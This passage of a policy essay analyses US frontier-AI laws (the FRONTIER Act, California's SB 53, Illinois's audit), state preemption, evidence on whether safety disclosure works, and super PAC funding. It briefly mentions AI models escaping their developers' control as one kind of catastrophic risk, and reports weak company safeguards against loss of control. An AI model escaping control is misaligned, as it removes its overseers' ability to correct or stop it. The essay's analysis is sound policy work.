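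The bill also goes beyond disclosure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods after a written finding.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House Accord

Anthropic's draft bill builds on a policy framework the company published in June 2026. The thresholds in the table come from that framework. Covered companies would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

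The draft gives the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act does. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk, in the near future, of a disaster on the scale SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders, though going to court could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so legislators have reason to look closely at the limits it proposes on the government.

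The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These measures could improve a company's conduct, but none of them makes anything public by itself. The accord also has no legal force, so the public couldn't sue if a company ignored it or kept its auditor's findings secret.

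### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt all state regulation of a subject, even rules that don't conflict with federal law.

The president can't preempt a state law by executive order alone; he needs a court or Congress to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputes that either the president or the FTC has the authority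 to override state laws.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft was much narrower. It would have preempted only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. The line between developing a model and releasing it isn't always clear, but the Future of Privacy Forum thought the three frontier laws would be the most affected.

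The FRONTIER Act lists subjects instead. Under section 9(b) as introduced, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and assessments of how developers manage that risk;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing new. But the clause would ban enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it would cover existing laws too. The sponsors clearly intended this, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. A court would probably have to settle the question.

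Several kinds of state law would survive. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include the consumer-protection law that California is using to sue OpenAI. They could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. California's training-data law would probably survive too, because the bill preempts disclosure rules only if they relate to catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections also seem likely to survive, since an employee's report isn't a disclosure "by a developer".

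States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue companies for breaking the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would stand, but that Trahan had not yet released the full text.

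### What would happen to Illinois's audit?

Illinois's yearly audit is broader than the one the FRONTIER Act would require. From 2028, Illinois's auditor must check a large developer's main disclosures as well as its framework, and consider whether its public statements are misleading. The FRONTIER Act's auditor would check only whether the company had complied with its framework.

Suppose Alder has spent $6 billion on AI over three years, which makes it a large developer under the federal bill but not a very large one. Birch has grown to $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over the same period. Illinois would audit both companies.

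| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Illinois's audit | Illinois's audit |
| Section 9(b) as introduced | A federal audit of its framework only | No audit |
| Floor preemption | The federal audit, and probably the rest of Illinois's | Illinois's audit |

Under section 9(b), nobody would routinely check whether Alder's transparency report was true. If Alder had inflated the results of its biological trial, a federal auditor might never look at them. Birch would not be audited at all, because it has spent less than $1 billion. The federal thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois law does not, such as a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending. Floor preemption would keep companies like both Birch and the start-up covered.

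Under the floor, courts would need a way to decide whether a state law is "more protective". The federal law would require licensed assessors to judge the quality of precautions at a company in the very large tier, which Illinois doesn't require, but Illinois's auditor would check more of the company's public statements. If a court compared the two systems as a whole, it might decide that the federal one was stronger and strike down Illinois's audit for that company. If it compared them duty by duty, the check on public statements would probably survive. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying in the bill how to compare them.

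State enforcement could also end before the federal requirements begin. Section 9(b) has no start date, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California might immediately lose the power to enforce Alder's framework, but Alder would not have to publish a federal one until 1 July 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, wants Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. This seems an easy improvement, since companies already follow the state rules and could continue with little extra effort.

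### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard often begin with cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is very weak evidence about three similar laws that apply mainly to a few rich companies.

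Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, told the panel that Keith covered that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company can't easily meet both requirements. The frontier laws mostly don't conflict like this. The three states' deadlines for incident reports differ, but Alder could meet all of them by writing one report within 72 hours and sending it to four offices. This is a nuisance that could become more serious if 20 states passed their own versions.

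The best argument for federal rules is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. A model trained in California could help someone attack Texas, and Texans currently depend on what California chose to require. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should address these risks.

But this is an argument for having a federal law, and a floor would provide one. To justify overriding stricter state laws, supporters need to show that those laws do harm. They could argue that a company can't practically build a separate frontier model for Illinois, so one state's legislature can end up setting policy for the whole country. That is a fair objection to a state rule that delayed or changed a model, but a weaker one to a duty to publish information, because people in other states can also read what the company publishes.

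### The case for state freedom

State lawmakers argue that they can respond faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after its governor signed it, while Congress has considered many AI bills and passed few. Fiefia criticised the idea of a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The objection applies even more to section 9(b) as introduced, which never expires. If a new danger appeared in 2029, states could not require companies to disclose information about it until Congress changed the law.

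States also test ideas that Congress can copy. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, and by July the sponsors had switched to the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois use. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit closely resembles Illinois's. If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would not have had the Illinois audit to learn from.

This argument is weaker if states copy one another, as New York largely copied California. It also depends on someone comparing the results, and Illinois's audits won't produce any until at least 2028.

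In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court, including, presumably, laws that Congress never meant to touch. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggested to the panel that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. States and companies would then have much less to fight over, because few state laws would go beyond the federal one.

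### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's own bill, Utah's HB 286, shows how the federal government can influence state law without preempting it. The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and applied its heaviest duties only to companies with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would have needed a child protection plan too. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

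On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter had no legal force, and other things may have contributed to the bill's failure. But Utah's Republican leaders had an obvious reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. The White House had no federal replacement to offer. Five weeks later, it published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

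Opposition from Washington doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. Section 9(b) as introduced would probably block the bill's safety plans and incident reports but not its child protection plans. If federal law set only a floor, Utah could keep any part of the bill that was stricter.

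### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was a prominent campaign issue, and AI groups spent heavily in the election. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

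The result strengthens supporters of a floor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would set a floor, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits concerning AI systems that help build new models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is joining the House and wants federal transparency rules with independently verified safety standards.

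A federal law would still face obstacles under a new majority. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, 56 votes are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Those votes may be harder to get if Trahan loses Obernolte's support.

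Democrats also disagree among themselves about how far to go. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Some members who want a pause may consider a disclosure law too weak, while others may accept it as a first step.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be very comprehensive.

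## Does disclosure make AI development safer?

A disclosure law makes AI development safer only if companies disclose more than they otherwise would, the disclosures change what the companies do, and those changes reduce harm. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical large developer, publishes how often its filters miss dangerous requests. Publishing this embarrassing figure makes people safer only if it leads Alder to improve the filters, and the better filters then stop an attacker who would have got past the old ones.

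There is decent evidence about how much companies disclose, some about whether disclosure changes their behaviour, and very little about harm.

### How open companies were before the laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of openness in the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has published enough detail. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or publish more information.

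The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Results were very uneven on the indicators closest to the subject of SB 53.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| How it protects model weights from theft | 8 |
| The thresholds at which it considers a risk too high | 7 |
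| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let others repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with its test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation for the gap between 12 and four that capability results help sell a model, while risk results might help someone sue.

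The sharp drop in the average score from 2024, when it was 58, is weak evidence that companies became less open, because the index itself changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The 2023 average was 37. Two facts that don't depend on the scoring do suggest that companies became less forthcoming. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted agreed to write a report for the index, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, also stopped publishing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, which it had published a year earlier.

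These results are a baseline for SB 53 rather than a test of it, because the researchers finished the index in December 2025 and the law took effect in January 2026. A reasonable test would score the same indicators again and compare companies the law covers with those it doesn't. Google and Meta were not among the four companies that published risk results at release. If they now do so for every new frontier model, while companies outside the law don't, SB 53 would be a likely cause. European penalties, which began in August 2026, and New York's law, which starts in January 2027, would complicate the comparison. If any company prepared early for SB 53, the law's effect would also look smaller than it was.

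Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored about 11 points higher than those that didn't, but companies that already disclose more may be more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues believe that the code, which came out midway through their work, had not yet changed how much companies disclosed. It may have changed what they wrote about, since Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code lists for companies to assess, to its safety framework.

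The evidence that companies disclose more when asked is better. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the index team requested reports. In 2025, exchanges with companies after the first round of scoring raised the average score by almost ten points. If academics with no legal power can achieve this, a legal duty backed by fines will probably achieve more, at least for the items the law lists.

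### Do disclosure rules favour large companies?

Critics often argue that disclosure rules favour large incumbents, which can afford the lawyers and staff to comply. The index only weakly supports this. The six established technology firms averaged 46 points and the seven start-ups 36, but without IBM the established firms averaged 37. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third. They sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and having such customers seems to matter more than size.

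The cost of compliance is a better argument. Suppose that writing a framework, summarising tests and answering regulators costs $3 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.075% of Alder's $4 billion revenue, 0.6% for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, and 7.5% for Birch, the invented start-up with $40 million. SB 53 exempts Birch from most of this work, so the burden relative to revenue is greatest for companies just above the threshold. I expect they would notice the cost but not fail because of it.

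A legislature can reduce the burden on small developers or get the same safety information from everyone, but it can't fully do both.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The number of documents companies publish is a poor measure of their content. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI examined the frameworks that 12 companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Six other companies had also pledged to publish frameworks but published none. The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

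Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI had 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. Some of the gaps were nearly universal:

- Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the others scored 10% at most.
- No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check.
- The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.
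- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Anthropic's score of 34% measures its promises against a deliberately ambitious standard, not its safety relative to an airline's. The researchers didn't score conduct, so a careful company would do badly if its framework were short, and a careless company could do well by promising things it never did. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

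If one company adopted the best existing promise on each of the 65 criteria, it would score 54%, three times the median. So most frameworks are weak even by the industry's own standards. The 54% figure is slightly generous, because a company that isn't building the most dangerous models can promise a lot without giving up much. On 16 of the criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers consider the leading developers.

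Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own ideas than for letting outsiders hold them to account. SB 53, however, relies on them for outside accountability. For example, in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, perhaps because of the legal deadline. The researchers scored the company's older, voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive, but the law might not apply to that policy.

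### How disclosure could change what companies do

The most obvious way disclosure can make AI development safer is through outside criticism. For example, a biologist reads that Alder's threshold for biological risk is 70% and explains publicly why that is too high, and Alder lowers it to protect its reputation. This works only if the reader understands the test and the company cares what she thinks.

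Disclosure also lets people compare rivals. If one company publishes a precaution, others find it harder to claim that the precaution is impossible. Judging by the index, this pressure seems to work mainly on companies near the bottom. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, took the five middle places out of 13. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in coming first.

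Comparison can also lower standards. Google DeepMind's framework now allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. If every company reasons this way, weaker safeguards at one give all the others a reason to weaken theirs.

Liability gives Alder a reason to check its published claims carefully, because a court can examine them. But liability also strengthens the objection that disclosure rewards companies that test less. That objection applies to released models as much as to internal use.

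A fixed list of questions would also help here. Suppose Alder tests for five dangers and finds a problem with one, while a rival tests for two and finds nothing. The rival looks safer if each company writes its own summary. A form that asks both about the same five dangers would require the rival to write "not tested" three times. The index works roughly like this, since it gives a company that ran no risk test the same zero as one that hid the result. A company could still run an easy test, so the form should also ask how it ran each one.

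Finally, preparing for scrutiny may change a company. Someone at Alder who has to write down who can stop a release may discover that nobody knows. There is a little evidence for this too, since some companies set up internal processes in 2024 to prepare their reports for the index. Those processes changed how the companies handled information, but nobody has shown that they changed how the companies built models.

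Publication hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI dangerously accelerating research. The next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, which should at least give critics stated reasons to challenge.

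### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Stating a reason may not restrain a company much either, as the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests. Anthropic published the policy in 2023 and called it "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

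In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that removed the commitment to pause on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic dropped the pledge even though it knew that readers would compare the old and new versions line by line. It explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Openness did not prevent the change, even at the company that had scored highest for its published commitments.

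SB 53 was already in force, but it probably had little influence because Anthropic had a separate compliance framework. The episode is therefore better evidence about publicity in general than about the law.

Anthropic's decision to abandon the pledge shows that a company can retreat from an important safety promise in full public view. A defender of disclosure could say that Anthropic might have abandoned the pledge sooner, or gone further, if nobody had been watching, and one case can't rule that out.

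Competition probably explains why. If Alder stops work for six months and its rivals don't, Alder loses customers and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. Publishing this reasoning doesn't change the incentive to keep working, but a rule that made all the companies pause under the same conditions would.

Critics should also be careful not to criticize only the companies that break clear promises, because companies will then learn to make vague ones. In most frameworks, the company says that it may consider pausing, or that it will act as appropriate. A company that uses those words never has to announce that it has changed its mind. Anthropic's retreat was news because its original promise was clear enough for people to tell that the company had backed away from it.

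### Does disclosure replace stronger rules?

According to Anthropic's page on the policy, the new version centers on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. So the company gave up a promise to act and committed to publishing more. Critics make a similar complaint about California, where SB 53 dropped the stricter duties of SB 1047. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) lists extensive testing before and after launch among those duties.

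Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) puts the criticism most sharply. It compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. It argues that catastrophic risk calls for "verified compliance", while the law supplies only "disclosure of intent". The comparison measures how far SB 53 falls short of one preferred model of regulation, not how the law affects safety, but the paper's description of the law is largely fair.

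Without SB 53, California would probably have had no frontier AI law in 2025 rather than a stronger one, because Governor Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill. SB 53 has not stopped legislators from going further. Illinois added audits to the same template within a year, and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act want to let the government suspend dangerous models. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will give Congress evidence to work with.

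The objection is much stronger against a federal law that overrides state laws. If Congress passed a disclosure standard and cancelled Illinois's broader audits, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done, a weaker rule would replace a stronger one. People who support transparency as a first step therefore have good reason to care about preemption.

### What happened in other fields

AI disclosure laws are too new to have produced evidence about their effect on harm, but governments have used disclosure in other fields for decades. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, studies laws that make organisations publish standard facts for a particular purpose, which it calls targeted transparency. This works as a cycle in which people use the facts to make different choices, and the organisation notices and improves. The book argues that it works best when the facts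 fit into decisions people already make and the organisation can see how people are responding.

A restaurant's hygiene grade fits this description well. A diner sees the letter in the window just as she is deciding where to eat, and a restaurant with a C sees its tables empty. Los Angeles County introduced such grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that they cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. It became a standard example of disclosure that works. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with more data and found no evidence of an effect on illness. An outbreak of salmonella before the grades began had distorted the original comparison. (Daniel Ho was later a senior adviser on the Bommasani and colleagues report that shaped SB 53.)

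Emissions reporting is a more encouraging example, and closer to the case of AI. The studies in the Ninth Circuit's climate case linked it to cuts of about 7% to 8%. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but most of the people harmed by emissions are not the polluter's customers. Victims of an AI catastrophe, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, may likewise never have used the model, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing another company's. The emissions studies suggest that disclosure can sometimes work even when the people at risk are not customers, perhaps through investors, employees or the threat of regulation.

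The parallel with emissions disclosure is limited because catastrophic risk has no agreed unit. Companies can measure emissions in tonnes by agreed methods and cut them a little each year, so an investor can see that a factory emits 8% less than last year. She has no similar way to see whether a model has become less likely to help a terrorist.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic about disclosure in general. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it usually fails because too much has to go right. Legislators must choose the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and ordinary people must read them, understand them and use them in an unfamiliar decision. Software licences are an extreme case. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000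 opened the licence agreement.

### Will anyone use the paperwork?

Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude won't read a system card of several hundred pages either, and SB 53 would almost certainly fail if it depended on them. But most of its disclosures are useful mainly to researchers, journalists, rival companies and officials, and a few good readers can be enough. If one biologist finds a serious flaw in Alder's virus test and a newspaper reports it, millions of people can benefit without opening the document.

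AI tools are also making it easier to find and read what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about six companies that hadn't submitted reports to the index. On average, it found more relevant material than the human team for 13 of the 100 indicators, and less for eight. It was best at collecting scattered facts and worst at finding details that required a close reading of long technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its work. Even so, a small watchdog group with such a tool could follow many more companies than it could by hand.

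That answers the complaint that nobody will read the documents, but not the complaint that they contain nothing worth reading. Legislators can test each item by asking who would act differently after learning it. A list of the languages that Birch's model supports would change nobody's decision about safety. The share of dangerous requests that get past its filters might lead a customer to choose another model, an insurer to raise its premium, or an official to ask questions. The paperwork objection is a good reason to drop items like the language list and to define items like the filter figure more precisely.

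This objection is a poor reason to reject all disclosure, because outsiders have sometimes acted on what they learned. News of the Hugging Face intrusion led to a lawsuit, an outside investigation and a call for a stronger law. But on the state's reading, SB 53 hadn't required a report, so the news came out because the companies chose to disclose it, and Hugging Face, as a victim, had its own reasons to do so.

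### Why the effect on harm is hard to measure

Even if a disclosure law worked very well, its effect might not be visible in the record of disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and disclosure halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Because a safe decade would be almost as likely either way, legislators could learn very little from one about whether the law had worked. Researchers misjudged the effect of the restaurant grades for years, even though they had thousands of hospital admissions to study.

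Researchers would learn more from events that happen often enough to measure, such as intrusions into other organisations' computers, safeguards that fail when someone tests them, and thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. If these became rarer among companies that had to disclose more, and the companies were still looking just as hard for them, that would be reasonable evidence that the laws were reducing risk. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of these events, so California is collecting little of the evidence it would need to judge the law.

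## Who pays for the campaign for AI transparency?

Public First Action's three super PACs spent over $26 million on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly to help candidates who support safeguards for AI. The public can identify the donors behind only a small part of that money. The rest passed through a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors, a legal arrangement that many American political groups use.

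### How a donor's name disappears

A super PAC exists to influence elections. It may accept unlimited sums from people, companies, unions and other committees, and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it works independently of them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a "social welfare" organisation under the tax code, and can keep its donors secret. It can educate the public, campaign for new laws and do some election work, but election work can't be its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take this to mean election work must be less than half of its spending.

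Suppose Nora, a retired software engineer, wants to spend $1 million on helping candidates who favour AI regulation. If she gives it to a super PAC, the FEC will publish her name, along with her employer and occupation if she has them. She could also take another route:

1. On 1 February, Nora gives $1 million to a nonprofit.
2. On 15 February, the nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC.
3. In March, the super PAC buys television ads, which carry the super PAC's name.
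4. In April, the super PAC files its quarterly report and lists the nonprofit as the donor.

A voter who reads the super PAC's report learns the nonprofit's name but not who funded the nonprofit. The super PAC has followed the rules, because the nonprofit was its donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the usual term, "dark money" groups, for organisations that spend on elections without disclosing the source of their money.

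Even the nonprofit may be unable to tell which ad Nora paid for. If it keeps her $1 million in the same account as everyone else's gifts, it can only decide how much to spend on each activity, not whose money to spend on it.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in November 2025: Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) gives the date). When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the group, it listed four shared policy priorities:

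- transparency rules that show the public how frontier developers manage risk;
- a strong federal framework for AI, and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted regulation of the most immediate dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The nonprofit works with three super PACs. Public First, the bipartisan one, passes nearly all its money to the other two. It had bought no election ads by early December 2026, according to the *Public First* page (2026) of Transformer's online tracker of FEC filings.

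Jobs and Democracy, which Carson leads, supports Democrats. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) puts the PAC's election spending at $18.49 million by 1 December. More than four-fifths of that supported Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher.

Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican races. It spent $7.88 million on ten candidates, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The largest sum, $1.49 million, supported Carlos De La Cruz in Texas.

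### The money, date by date

FEC filings are good evidence of gifts to the super PACs. The public knows about gifts to the nonprofit only from what the donor or the nonprofit chooses to announce. The table combines both kinds of evidence.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | The nonprofit gave Defending Our Values $50,000 | FEC filing |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit | Donor's statement |
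| 17–24 February | The nonprofit gave its super PACs $5.5 million | FEC filings |
| 4 May | Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million | FEC filing |
| 8–11 June | Four Anthropic employees and one Google DeepMind employee gave Public First $2.4 million | FEC filing |
| 30 June | The nonprofit said it had raised over $80 million | Its own statement |
| 21 July | Anthropic announced another $20 million for the nonprofit | Donor's statement |
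| 30 September | The nonprofit's gifts to its super PACs had reached about $24.3 million | FEC filings |

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the spring gifts. After Amodei, the largest donors were Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000), all of Anthropic, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind ($250,000). Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, gave $5,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000 earlier in the year. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending in Washington.

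Citation Needed's *Public First*, another online tracker, groups donors by employer, so these personal gifts to the super PACs are easy to mistake for gifts from the employers. Its list includes $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", which came from six people who work at Anthropic, and $500,000 under "University of California", which came from Cohen.

Many people also wrongly assumed that Anthropic's corporate gift could be spent on federal elections. The company's February announcement didn't mention any restriction on election spending, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections".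 Transformer, which had made the same mistake, suggested that the confusion had probably helped Public First Action look like a stronger opponent than it was.

In July, Anthropic (2026) described the restriction more broadly, saying it covered both gifts and applied to state and local elections as well as federal ones. Anthropic can still support candidates through AnthroPAC, a committee it set up in April. Its employees fund the committee and can each give up to $5,000 per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

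Reports differ on how much of the $80 million total came from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, $20 million of it arrived in the ten days before the announcement, and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given nothing since its first gift. If so, other donors had supplied over $60 million, and Anthropic's July gift took the total past $100 million. Scripps News reported in September that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million, which would leave about $40 million from everyone else.

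Scripps may have compared Anthropic's later total of $40 million with a fundraising figure from before the second gift. Axios' version seems more likely, since Anthropic announced that gift three weeks after the $80 million figure came out. But Anthropic could have paid before the announcement, and the nonprofit doesn't publish donor records that could settle the question.

### The $5.5 million calculation

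In April 2026, Transformer argued that people other than Anthropic must have secretly supplied at least $5.5 million of the network's election money. The argument goes like this:

1. By the end of March, Public First Action had given its super PACs about $5.5 million.
2. Super PACs exist to influence elections, so the nonprofit intended the money for that purpose.
3. Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to use its gift to influence federal elections.
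4. The $5.5 million therefore came from other donors, none of whom the nonprofit has named.

The payments in Citation Needed's dated list add up to the same sum, $5.55 million. The nonprofit sent $50,000 in December, then six payments in February of $1.5 million, $1.5 million, $1 million, $650,000, $500,000 and $350,000.

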